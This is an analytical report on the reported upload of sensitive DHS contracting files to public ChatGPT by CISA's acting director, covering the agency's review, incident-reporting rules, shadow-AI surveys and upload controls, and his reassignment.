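The effect of the uploads is harder to establish. DHS could tell from the files how much harm their exposure might do. To find out who had gained access to them, it would have needed to know the settings on the acting director's account and whether anyone at OpenAI had opened his chats. He could have supplied the settings, but only OpenAI could have told DHS whether its staff had opened the chats. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted the company about removing the files, and the published accounts of the review do not mention any contact. DHS may therefore have judged how sensitive the files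 were without finding out what had happened to them.

A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, claimed that the alerts were not acted upon. The reported meetings contradict this, as does the article the note cites, *Trump's acting cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive government docs to ChatGPT* (Whittaker, 2026), which reported that DHS officials tried to determine whether the uploads had done any harm. The claim would be fair if it meant only that the alerts did not stop the files from leaving. But if the officials' account is true, DHS did not ignore the alerts, and if it is false, there is little reason to believe there were any alerts.

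Nobody has reported that the review led to any of the possible sanctions for Gottumukkala, which ranged from retraining to the suspension or loss of his security clearance. His conversation with Costello and Fisher about handling FOUO material resembles retraining, though they may only have been gathering facts. The 2004 directive made supervisors responsible for discipline, so disciplining him would presumably have been up to Noem, who had picked him for CISA.

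The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to ensure that all staff are held accountable for following its information security programme, so his seniority should not have protected him. It also requires agencies to consult their general counsel and inspector general about security incidents "as appropriate", so Mazzara's involvement was fairly routine. The DHS inspector general could have examined the case more independently than officials who answered to Noem, but nobody has reported that DHS informed that office.

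No outcome of the review has become public. TechRepublic wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear what, if anything, the review had concluded. Neither DHS nor Grassley appears to have published the unredacted copy he requested.

Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA again on 11 June about a different leak. A contractor's employee had reportedly left CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Grassley mentioned his earlier letter and still referred to "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information. He did not mention a reply, but this is only weak evidence that he had not received one, because the new letter was mainly about the GitHub leak.

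In the GitHub case, a CISA spokesperson said there was "no indication that any sensitive data was compromised". McCarthy's quoted statements about ChatGPT include no such assurance. If the review had found no harm, the agency would have had good reason to say so in January, when it was defending Gottumukkala. But McCarthy may have avoided the subject because describing the findings would have confirmed that a review took place.

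### When an agency must tell Congress

The U.S. Code requires an agency to notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred. The uploads probably did not qualify as one, although they may well have counted as an ordinary security incident.

The legal definition of an incident, which Young quotes, includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so an employee can cause an incident without doing any harm. Agencies must report incidents to CISA, which passes the details to the White House budget office every month. If the uploads broke DHS policy, the department should have reported them to CISA, which the acting director was running.

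A major incident must be likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to a public interest such as national security, foreign relations, the economy or public confidence. A breach of personal information can also qualify if it is likely to cause the same kinds of harm, and an agency must treat it as major if it affects at least 100,000 people. Young issued these instructions five days before President Biden left office, but they covered the fiscal year that included August 2025. The White House's list of later memos, which runs to June 2026, shows no replacement.

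A handful of contracting files is unlikely to contain personal details of 100,000 people. A detailed description of a federal network's defences might meet the national security test, but no official has said that the files included one. The best argument for treating the uploads as a major incident is probably that public confidence in federal cybersecurity may fall if its leader mishandles sensitive files. But the public didn't know about the uploads in August 2025, and if bad publicity were enough, many embarrassing mistakes would count as major incidents.

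It was up to DHS to decide whether the incident was major. Young's memo assigns that analysis to the agency's chief information officer, its chief information security officer and whoever is responsible for the affected system or mission, so McCord should have taken part. The seven-day limit for telling Congress starts only when the agency has reason to conclude that the incident was major. DHS could also have told Congress voluntarily, as the memo allows for lesser incidents.

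No outlet has reported that DHS did so. Thompson's committee, House Homeland Security, is one of those that must receive notice of a major incident, but in his published statements he cited only press reports of the uploads. Grassley's questions are weaker evidence, because the memo lists the Judiciary committees as recipients only when a major incident involves personal information.

Each agency also sends Congress an annual report with its total number of security incidents and more detail on the serious ones. If DHS recorded the uploads as a minor incident in August 2025, Congress may have been told of them only as part of that year's total.

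## Whether this was shadow AI, and what reduces the risk

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without authorisation from the organisation's security staff. The uploads don't fit that definition, because CISA had given Gottumukkala permission to use ChatGPT. The usual remedies for shadow AI, blocking public chatbots and providing an approved one, would not have changed much, since DHS had already done both. Software that blocked uploads of files marked sensitive, or a rule that an agency head's exception needs approval from someone who doesn't work for them, would have addressed the problem more directly. There is little evidence on how well any of these measures works.

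### The practitioners' warnings

Alastair Paterson of Harmonic Security told ITPro that the incident showed "any organization is susceptible to the risk of shadow AI" and that controls were urgently needed. Carl Wearn of Mimecast warned that once someone enters a contract or an email into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds". Both work for companies that sell security products.

Wearn said workers use unapproved tools because they "are under pressure to move faster", not because they are careless, although ITPro summarised him as saying they are simply careless. If he is right, telling staff to be more careful will achieve little, and organisations would do better to give them a fast tool they are allowed to use. He also wanted managers to set clear guidelines and lead by example, which is awkward for CISA because its acting director had reportedly uploaded the files himself.

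### Whether the label fits

Bloomberg Law used "Shadow AI" in its headline but reported that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception. ITPro defines the term more strictly, as tools that security teams have not expressly authorised, which leaves those teams unable to track what staff upload. CISA had authorised ChatGPT for him, and if the anonymous officials are right, security sensors detected the uploads.

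The best case for using the label anyway is that the exception probably did not cover FOUO files, so the uploads were unauthorised even though the tool was not. But on that reading, any breach of a data rule that involves a chatbot is shadow AI, and the term no longer helps anyone find the cause. Three simple cases show why the cause matters:

| Case | Example | Shadow AI? | What would help most |
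|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool, forbidden data | A Coast Guard member pastes classified text into DHSChat | No | Training, and software that checks what staff enter |
| Unapproved tool, harmless data | An employee shortens a published safety leaflet with a personal chatbot account | Yes | An approved tool that does the job as well |
| A senior person's exception | A technology office unblocks a website for the head of its own agency | No | Approval from outside the agency, with written limits |

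The leaflet does no harm, though the security team cannot know what the employee will enter next. The classified text could do great harm even in a tool that everyone involved had approved. The CISA case, as the officials described it, combines an exception for a senior person with data that almost certainly should not have gone into the tool.

It would have been shadow AI if Gottumukkala had kept using ChatGPT after his exception ended, for instance on a personal phone, but no official has alleged that he did.

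### How common unapproved AI use is

The survey ITPro cited came from BlackFog (2026), a company that sells software to stop data theft. BlackFog happened to publish it on 27 January, the day of the Politico story. Sapio Research questioned 2,000 employees in November 2025, half in the United Kingdom and half in the United States, all at companies with more than 500 staff. According to the release, 49% "reported using AI tools not sanctioned by their employer at work". That could include both people who tried a chatbot once and people who use one every day.

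According to the same release, 33% had shared research or data sets with unsanctioned tools, 27% had shared employee data such as names and pay, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data. The release gives the 33% as a share of "employees", which could mean all 2,000 or only those who used unsanctioned tools. If it means all 2,000, about two-thirds of the people who used such tools had put research or data into them. If it means only those users, about 16% of all employees had done so.

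Other surveys have produced similar or higher figures. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports one by the computer security website Cybernews. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers people who hide their use of banned tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that staff are working around the tools their employers supply. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) gives a figure for Dutch local government.

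| Survey | Who answered | Main result | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees of larger companies | 49% use unsanctioned tools | BlackFog, security software |
| Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | 59% use unapproved tools | Cybernews |
| Udinmwen | Office workers | Two-thirds secretly use banned tools | Apparently PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures |
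| Hale | Workers | Half use unapproved tools every month | Apparently Ricoh, which sells office technology |
| NL Times | Dutch IT decision-makers | 55% of municipal employees use AI tools | Uniserver, a cloud provider |

The Dutch figure is the only one about government, and it is the weakest. According to Uniserver's *Half of municipal employees use AI on their own initiative*, the research firm Motivaction surveyed 1,023 IT decision-makers in August 2025, of whom 78 worked in government. The respondents were therefore not ordinary municipal employees. Even a random sample of 78 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Uniserver sells privately hosted Dutch cloud services and uses its account of the survey to recommend AI that runs on Dutch infrastructure.

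The surveys' questions differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. They variously cover using an unapproved tool, using one every month and secretly using a banned one, so a rise from 49% in one survey to 66% in another may reflect only the wording. None of the five surveys comes from a university or a statistics office, and nearly all the sponsors sell products or services that managers worried about unapproved AI use might buy. It is still fairly safe to conclude that unapproved use is common, since even half of BlackFog's figure would be about a quarter of the workforce.

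None of them measured US federal employees. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, told a House roundtable in April 2026 that he was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots (Rep. Dave Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). There is no good figure to show whether his alarm is justified.

More basically, these surveys also leave out people who, like Gottumukkala, put the wrong data into an AI tool they are allowed to use. They count people who use unsanctioned tools, and he could truthfully have answered no if asked in July 2025 whether he used any.

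The results on seniority are more relevant. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, against 37% of people in administrative roles. That question measured opinion, but Cybernews asked about behaviour, and 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved tools, compared with 59% of all respondents. Senior people may feel freer to ignore the rules, or freer to admit it. They also tend to handle more sensitive documents, so if the pattern is real, an organisation that relaxes its controls for them does so where mistakes do the most harm.

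### Eindhoven's uploads

The Dutch city of Eindhoven is a closer comparison than any survey, because its council found staff uploads in its own network traffic. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises reports by the Dutch broadcasters Omroep Brabant and NOS that municipal staff uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI websites, including ChatGPT, in the autumn of 2025. The data included documents under the Dutch Youth Act, internal reports and CVs, and most of it came from departments that provide care and support.

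The council discovered this by checking a sample of its outgoing traffic. On 23 October it reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority and banned its staff from public AI websites. It said it could not establish how much staff had uploaded, but NOS reported in June 2026 that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. By then the council had asked OpenAI to delete the documents but had received no confirmation.

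Eindhoven's case is the closest available answer to Grassley's question about whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the CISA files. A public body can ask for deletion, but months later it may still not know whether the files are gone. By the time Eindhoven reported its leak, the court order that restricted OpenAI's deletions in the summer of 2025 no longer applied to new data or to European users' chats, so it is not an obvious explanation for the uncertainty.

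Eindhoven's staff uploaded far more than the four or so files reported at CISA, and exposing information about children in care is probably more harmful than exposing most contracting papers. But the council identified the problem, told the regulator and changed its rules on a publicly recorded date. DHS has not publicly acknowledged that its review took place.

In *AI in the Workplace*, a note to employers, Westhoeve (2026), a lawyer at the Dutch firm Ploum, blamed "ignorance and convenience" rather than malice. That is believable for a care worker with a long report to summarise and no rule against using ChatGPT. It is harder to apply to Gottumukkala, who had to ask for an exception.

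### The Pentagon and DeepSeek

Paterson's example, the use of DeepSeek at the Pentagon, was shadow AI in the full sense. Employees connected their work computers to the Chinese company's servers for at least two days in January 2025 before the Pentagon began to block the site, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based largely on unnamed sources. Under DeepSeek's privacy policy, users' data was stored on servers in China and subject to Chinese law. Some military personnel had been downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code since autumn 2024, but security teams were not worried because they had not realised it came from China.

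Lawmakers then asked the Pentagon much the same questions that Grassley would ask CISA a year later. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2025), they asked how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether those servers could have extracted sensitive information, and what the department was doing to limit its devices to apps with a "justified and approved need".

At the same time, thousands of defence personnel were using DeepSeek with permission. They reached it through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that, according to its founder, did not connect them to Chinese servers. So whether employees' data went to China depended on how they accessed the model. The choice between public ChatGPT and a government version of it is similar, although the danger is smaller because OpenAI is an American company.

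### Blocking public chatbots

Blocking AI sites is cheap and easy to explain, and it probably stops most casual use on work computers. The US Department of Agriculture recorded and stopped one attempt to reach DeepSeek in roughly the first half of 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The department used a Microsoft product that rates websites by risk, and it banned other public AI sites in the same way. The department did not say whether anyone had tried to reach DeepSeek before the block began, and its count would miss anyone who used a phone instead.

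Blocks also tend to have gaps at first. The Department of Transportation had trouble finding all of DeepSeek's web addresses. At the Pentagon, some employees saw "Website Blocked" the day after the order, while others could still open the chatbot. The Department of Energy tried to address the phone problem by extending its ban to personal devices that connect to its networks, but it would presumably struggle to enforce the ban on phones that never connect.

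The larger weakness is that people who want a tool will look for a way around the ban. A majority of office workers have done so, if the survey Udinmwen reports is roughly right. The ban may then leave an organisation worse off in one respect, because staff who use a chatbot secretly on a phone don't leave the records they would if they used it openly on the network.

Banning one company's product is easier to defend. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reports that DHS banned DeepSeek across these agencies in October 2026, a couple of days after the company released a new model. Federal staff have several American chatbots to choose from, so they lose little from this ban.

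CISA's block seems to have worked for the employees it covered. Nobody has reported another leak to ChatGPT from the agency that summer, though one may have gone unreported. The acting director's uploads were possible because the agency had deliberately made an exception to the block.

### Approved chatbots

The strongest argument for giving staff a good chatbot is that many of them will use some chatbot anyway. In BlackFog's survey, 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved one. A former government official similarly told FedScoop that Congress should help federal staff get better technology so that they don't need to turn to "worse Chinese models in the first place".

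The federal government has since moved far in this direction. In August 2025, the month DHS reportedly reviewed the uploads, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for a dollar a year, according to the South Korean news report *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026). Anthropic followed with similar terms, Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents, and Microsoft offered Copilot free for a year.

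Several departments now steer staff towards ChatGPT. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services urged employees to use it or Google's Gemini after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. The State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model for the same reason. The Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official use. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that the Pentagon planned to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for approved AI tools, in early July.

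The AI tools available to agencies are mostly different from the public ChatGPT that Gottumukkala reportedly used. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) describes newer OpenAI models reaching agencies through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised by FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. Documents entered into that version still go to OpenAI, but under a contract with the agency.

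The dollar-a-year offer has ended. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that its replacement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and charges agencies by how much they use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, agencies pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and get half off the usage charges. State, local and tribal governments can have the same terms. OpenAI says more than a million American public servants already use ChatGPT. Charging by use could backfire a little, because an agency that rations its approved chatbot to save money gives staff a reason to go back to the free one.

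It is less clear that approved tools reduce the use of unapproved ones. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement from a federal agency. Hale reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, even as companies adopt more AI than ever. A likely reason, given by the Journal of Accountancy, is that approved tools often fall short of what employees need. An approved chatbot therefore has to be about as good as the public ones, which improve every few months.

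When DHS banned commercial chatbots in May 2025, the Coast Guard told its members about the ban and three approved alternatives (DHSChat, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT) in the same notice, according to Murray. DHS was right to offer alternatives early, but if Gottumukkala already had access to DHSChat, having an approved tool was not enough to stop him from uploading documents to ChatGPT.

Illingworth points out that approving a tool can settle whether employees are allowed to use it, but not whether a particular use would look bad in an audit. Approved tools may make the audit easier, though. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, stores each prompt and answer where the organisation's administrators can search them. Illingworth also advises anyone who wants to use a personal account at work to get permission in writing. Written permission stating what the acting director could enter would resolve much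 of the argument about his exception.

CISA still blocked ChatGPT by default in January 2026, five months after OpenAI's first offer to agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another part of DHS, has been building its own platform for secure access to language models, with logging and built-in safeguards. DHS still listed the platform as not deployed in July, according to *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026). A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September, but published accounts of it do not mention whether the 2025 ban on commercial chatbots remains.

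### Filtering uploads

Filtering is the measure that best fits the reported facts. If CISA had set its monitoring software to block uploads of documents marked FOUO, instead of only raising an alert, Gottumukkala could have kept his exception and the files would probably not have reached ChatGPT.

Checking for standard labels would have worked much less well in Eindhoven, because a CV or a report on a child's care does not necessarily carry one. Software would have to recognise personal information from the content, which is harder and produces more false alarms. Federal agencies have an advantage because their staff label so much of what they write.

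Both organisations also detected uploads without stopping them. Eindhoven's sample check came after staff had uploaded a large number of documents. CISA's alerts led to a review by senior officials, but the review could not retrieve the files. OpenAI had not confirmed Eindhoven's deletion request by June 2026, so an agency should probably put more effort into stopping uploads than into cleaning up afterwards.

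A filter that wrongly blocks one upload in a hundred will irritate the people who use the chatbot most, who are also the most likely to switch to their phones. A sensible compromise would be to block documents with an official marking and log doubtful ones without blocking them. The evidence for filtering is mostly reasoning from how the software works, since neither case includes a trial of it.

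### Limiting exceptions for senior officials

Exceptions are sometimes necessary, and a good one is tied to a task. When the Department of Energy banned DeepSeek, it allowed conditional exceptions for AI research and development at its national laboratories. Researchers who study a Chinese model need to run it. CISA has given no comparable reason for Gottumukkala's exception.

It could also help to send a DHS agency head's request for an exception to the department's chief information officer. Gottumukkala's request went to his own subordinates. The approval could state the purpose, the kinds of data allowed and an end date, and the monitoring software could apply its strictest settings to the account while the exception lasted. None of this is expensive, though it might delay a new agency head by a few days.

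DHS has recently moved the other way, at least for its general rules on AI. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including outright prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive is looser about expiry than the exception CISA gave Gottumukkala.

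Bowman was mainly worried about surveillance, and the directive is not known to govern who can open ChatGPT. It also requires waivers to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. So the chief AI officer presumably could not use a waiver to let an official put controlled unclassified information into a consumer chatbot, which the National Archives' March 2026 notice prohibits. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted the condition would restrain anyone much, because a competent official could write a justification that explained away the conflict.

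## What the uploads cost Gottumukkala politically

Gottumukkala lost the leadership of CISA on 26 February 2026, thirty days after Politico reported the uploads, but the uploads were probably not the main reason. If the officials' account is right, DHS had known about them since August and had kept him in charge. By February he also faced disputes over a polygraph test and his chief information officer, and both political parties were complaining about the state of the agency. DHS gave him another job, and no outlet has reported a penalty for the uploads.

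### Grassley's eight questions

Thompson and Public Citizen attacked Gottumukkala as soon as the story broke. Grassley's letter of 5 February was milder but more awkward for the administration, because he is a Republican. He had also pressed CISA under both Biden and Trump, which makes it hard to dismiss his interest in the uploads as a partisan attack. He mentioned letters from July 2024 and March 2025 about a cyberattack that had exposed information on US infrastructure.

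He gave Gottumukkala two weeks, until 19 February, to answer eight questions.

| Grassley's question | What a full answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Are Politico's allegations accurate? | Whether Gottumukkala accepts that he uploaded the files |
| 2. Why did he seek permission, and on what basis did he get it? | Whether he needed something that DHSChat could not do, and whether anyone objected |
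| 3. What was the "short-term and limited" scope of his use, and what was the actual scope? | Whether he went beyond what CISA had approved |
| 4. Did anyone give him guidance on that scope? | How much of the blame belongs to the people who gave him access |
| 5. Which documents did he upload? | How many files there were and how sensitive they were |
| 6. What did the review find? | Whether DHS concluded that he had caused harm or broken its policy |
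| 7. Has anyone asked OpenAI to remove the documents, and if not, why not? | Whether DHS tried to limit the damage |
| 8. Has he kept using public ChatGPT for government business, and does he plan to? | Whether his use really ended in mid-July |

The third question is probably the hardest to answer safely, because the answer must cover both how Gottumukkala was permitted to use ChatGPT and how he actually used it. He would have to admit any difference between the two, and if there were none, CISA would have to explain why it had let him upload FOUO files.

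Grassley also wanted the records behind several of the answers, and he defined "records" to include emails, calendar entries, voicemail and drafts. These could show how Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT and whether he "forced CISA's hand", as one official put it.

Grassley did not ask whether DHS had disciplined Gottumukkala, or on what terms other employees had received their exceptions. The review might cover discipline, but CISA could answer all eight questions truthfully without showing whether it had treated him better than anyone else.

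It is not clear whether CISA ever replied, and no reply appears to be public. The letter was a request, not a subpoena. DHS funding was due to run out on 13 February, between the letter and the deadline, which could have slowed a reply. A week after the deadline, Gottumukkala was no longer at CISA, but the agency still had its records, so his successor, Nick Andersen, could have replied.

Grassley (2026) wrote to Andersen in June about the CISA passwords leaked on GitHub. One of his six new questions was about CISA's rules for contractors who use public versions of cloud platforms, an issue close to the one raised by the ChatGPT uploads. He cited his February letter as background but did not ask again for the answers. He may have received them privately, or he may have seen less point in pursuing an official who had left.

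Thompson also seems to have dropped the matter. In a 19 May letter to Andersen about the GitHub leak, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) worried about a "diminished security culture" at CISA. They connected it to the loss of nearly 1,000 staff and to the access given to Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Thompson and his co-signer, Delia Ramirez, did not mention Gottumukkala's uploads, which would have been an obvious example.

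### The hearing of 11 February

Six days after Grassley's first letter, Gottumukkala testified to the House subcommittee that decides the department's budget. Nobody asked him about the uploads. ChatGPT, the polygraph and Costello do not come up in CQ's transcript, *House Appropriations Subcommittee on Homeland Security Holds Hearing on Potential DHS Shutdown* (2026).

At the hearing, which was about funding, Gottumukkala (2026), in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala*, addressed the effects of a shutdown on CISA. Leaders of the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and two other DHS agencies did the same for theirs. Most Republicans asked about unpaid staff and delayed work. Democrats focused mainly on immigration enforcement, after federal agents had killed two American citizens in Minnesota the month before. Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat, spent her five minutes on Noem and told the witnesses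 she had no questions for them, but she complained that acting officials were running four of the five agencies represented. No one came much closer than that to asking whether Gottumukkala should be leading CISA.

Members could raise other subjects, however. One asked about the closure of El Paso's airspace the night before, and another described the laundry arrangements at a detention camp. No one asked about the ChatGPT uploads, which suggests that they were not a priority for this subcommittee two weeks after the story, though not that members thought them trivial. Members could also send written questions afterwards, which the transcript does not include.

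Republicans did scold Gottumukkala, but over CISA's reorganisation plan rather than the uploads. The chairman, Mark Amodei, said the subcommittee had asked for the plan "a while back" and had still not received it. He gave Gottumukkala until six o'clock that Friday to hand it over or explain why there was no plan. John Rutherford, a Florida Republican, told him "you guys have got to get your act together".

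Gottumukkala replied that CISA had not begun any reorganisation that would affect its core functions and was only putting people where it needed them. Rutherford said in that case it must have a plan. Gottumukkala said again that he would share one if CISA decided to reorganise. Earlier he had told Henry Cuellar, the senior Democrat, that there had been about 70 directed reassignments over the past year and that CISA had received more than 30 people in return. The subcommittee understandably suspected that a reorganisation was already happening.

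This exchange shows that two weeks before Gottumukkala lost the job, Republicans who controlled CISA's budget were openly annoyed with him for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

### The move to DHS headquarters

Late on Thursday 26 February, the administration replaced Gottumukkala with Andersen as acting director. DHS said the next day that Gottumukkala was now its director of strategic implementation, "as part of Secretary Noem's broader efforts to stop waste, fraud and abuse", Axios reported. The unnamed official who praised his "remarkable job" also said he would "continue his work to save taxpayer money", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026).

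That explains the new job's intended purpose, but not why he had to leave the old one, where the official said he was already saving money. The praise is also weak evidence, since departments routinely compliment the people they move, and Noem had picked him herself.

India West gave a less flattering account, citing a Politico report that Noem had hesitated to remove him. She reportedly feared that another prominent leadership failure would reflect badly on her while she was already under pressure over immigration. If that is accurate, the department saw the move as a removal, and Noem had her own reasons to describe it more favorably.

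The new post looks like a step down. Gottumukkala had run an agency of more than 2,000 people, and he apparently also gave up the deputy director's job DHS had hired him for. India West reported that the department's website did not list his new position and that his duties were unclear. No later post has been reported, so he may still hold it. But Noem has since left, and Markwayne Mullin was Secretary of Homeland Security by June, so a job created to serve her "broader efforts" may no longer exist.

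Andersen had the background that critics said Gottumukkala lacked. He had been chief information officer of the Coast Guard and then of the Navy, and Vermont's chief information security officer, and he was running CISA's cybersecurity division when he took over. Four CISA employees who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive all welcomed the change, and one called it "the best thing that's happened since this new administration". The four may not represent the workforce, but in the remarks quoted they talked about stability, priorities and the agency's losses, and none mentioned ChatGPT.

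Andersen was meant to serve only until the Senate confirmed Plankey, but Plankey withdrew in April. By November, Andersen was approaching the legal limit on his time as acting director, and leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee were publicly supporting him. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, Starks (2026) quoted Thompson as saying that Andersen had brought "much-needed stability" after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership".

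On 9 November, Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir (Matishak and Smalley, 2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*). At his confirmation hearing ten days later, LoSapio denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021 (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses while denying Jan. 6*). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). So in late November Andersen was still CISA's acting director, nine months after he replaced Gottumukkala.

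### Whether the uploads cost him the job

The case for blaming the uploads for Gottumukkala's departure rests mostly on timing. He had held his post for eight months when the press reported the uploads, and he left it one month later. Axios and Nextgov/FCW mentioned ChatGPT when they reported his departure. Cybersecurity Dive referred only to "a public AI tool", but counted the uploads among several episodes that had embarrassed CISA employees and raised questions about his fitness to lead.

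DHS knew about the uploads before Politico reported them. According to the officials, senior people at the department reviewed them in August 2025, and Gottumukkala then led CISA for another six months. Whatever the review concluded, the department evidently did not think the uploads required his removal. Only the publicity was new in January. A department may tolerate a lapse until it becomes public, so the uploads can't be ruled out, but they are a weak explanation by themselves.

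The publicity also covered two other disputes. Politico had reported on the polygraph on 21 December and on Costello in January, before House members asked about both at a hearing. MeriTalk's article on the departure named those two disputes as the reasons Gottumukkala had "faced scrutiny in recent months" and left out ChatGPT, although one of its reporters had covered the uploads a month earlier.

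The Costello dispute fits the timing at least as well. Gottumukkala had clashed with Costello, his chief information officer, and tried in January to fire or transfer him (accounts differ), but other political appointees blocked the move. It is unusual for an agency head to lose such a fight to his own side, and the defeat suggests that his support within the administration was already thin. On 26 February DHS moved Costello out, reportedly to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a few hours later it moved Gottumukkala too. Axios, citing Politico, reported that CISA's acting head of personnel, Kevin Diana, had also been reassigned. DHS may have moved Costello and Gottumukkala simply to end their dispute.

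Costello's office had received the request for ChatGPT, and he was one of the people who discussed the uploads with Gottumukkala in August. None of these accounts gives the chatbot as the cause of the two men's argument, which became public about five months after that meeting. As chief information officer and acting director, they could have disagreed about many other things.

The staff cuts are a more doubtful explanation. CISA lost about a third of its workforce, and the cuts demoralised those who stayed and alienated many of its partners in state and local government. But Gottumukkala was carrying out the administration's policy, so it would be odd if it punished him for that. In November 2025 he even sent DHS leaders a memo calling for more hiring to counter Russian and Chinese hackers, New India Abroad reported. None of the coverage suggests that the memo hurt him.

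The result could have hurt him. Axios reported that, in the week of his removal, CyberScoop described widespread concern about the agency's condition, including among Republican officials. Because of that concern and the complaints from Amodei and Rutherford, Noem could no longer treat criticism of CISA as coming only from Democrats.

The legal limit on his time as acting director probably did not force the change. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days, and he had served for about nine months. But a pending nomination pauses the limit, according to an expert quoted by Starks, and Trump had resubmitted Plankey's nomination earlier in the year.

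The uploads were probably one of several embarrassments that together made Gottumukkala a liability. He would probably still have been in difficulty by February without them. If they had been his only problem, DHS might have kept him despite the publicity, since it had apparently tolerated the uploads since August. A reader could reasonably give them more weight, because they were the easiest of the scandals to understand and to joke about. But nobody involved in the decision has said publicly that they were the reason.

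Public Citizen did not get the dismissal or public hearing it had called for. Gottumukkala stayed on the DHS payroll, and he seems to have left CISA without publicly answering any questions about ChatGPT.

### The charge of unequal treatment

In the same week that security software reportedly flagged Gottumukkala's uploads, DHS took away the security clearances of a group of his staff who had helped arrange his polygraph test and sent them home. He met senior officials to review his uploads and kept his job. On its face, DHS seems to have treated him more leniently than his staff.

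The fullest account of the polygraph dispute is a letter that five House Democrats, led by James Walkinshaw, sent to the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community on 13 March 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They drew partly on Politico and partly on information given to staff. They wrote that Gottumukkala asked in July 2025 to see material from a controlled access programme, a category of especially sensitive intelligence. To get such access, officials must need it for their work and pass a polygraph designed to detect ties to foreign intelligence services. According to the letter, he failed two of these tests.

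On Friday 1 August, the department's acting chief security officer, Michael Boyajian, told at least five career employees and one contractor that he had suspended their clearances. He accused the career employees of giving Gottumukkala false information about whether he had to take a polygraph. On Monday 4 August, CISA put them on administrative leave. They were still on leave, without clearances, in February 2026. If the ChatGPT alerts came that week, the uploads and the polygraph dispute may have reached the department within days of each other.

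DHS, however, called the polygraph "unsanctioned" and "misleading", and Gottumukkala rejects the claim that he failed it. By its account, he did not need to take a polygraph, and his staff talked him into one that nobody had properly authorised. If that is true, they deceived the head of their agency on a security matter, and suspending them during an investigation would be a normal response. But if the Democrats are right, the staff were only applying the rules that his own request had triggered. The dispute is over what the rules required and what the staff told him, and DHS has not published evidence on either.

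The Democrats have not been entirely consistent about Gottumukkala's request for intelligence. In December, Thompson, Himes and Swalwell wrote to Noem criticising him for seeking intelligence he had no need to know. The March letter, which Swalwell also signed, says that as acting director he had "a bona fide need" for it. The later version is more favourable to Gottumukkala because it makes his request look like part of the job, but it also helps the staff, since a legitimate request would have made the polygraph compulsory.

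None of the five Democrats mentioned ChatGPT. The comparison comes from putting the two sets of dates side by side, and it has several weaknesses:

- **The accusations differ.** DHS accused the staff of deceiving a superior about access to classified intelligence. The officials accused Gottumukkala of mishandling unclassified files. A security office would normally treat the first as a bigger threat.
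- **Suspension is not a verdict.** DHS took away the clearances while it investigated, and the employees reportedly stayed on full pay. That is still a heavy burden after six months, but it is not a finding of guilt.
- **His own treatment is mostly unknown.** DHS has not published the outcome of its review of the uploads. It may have reprimanded him or sent him for retraining without telling anyone.
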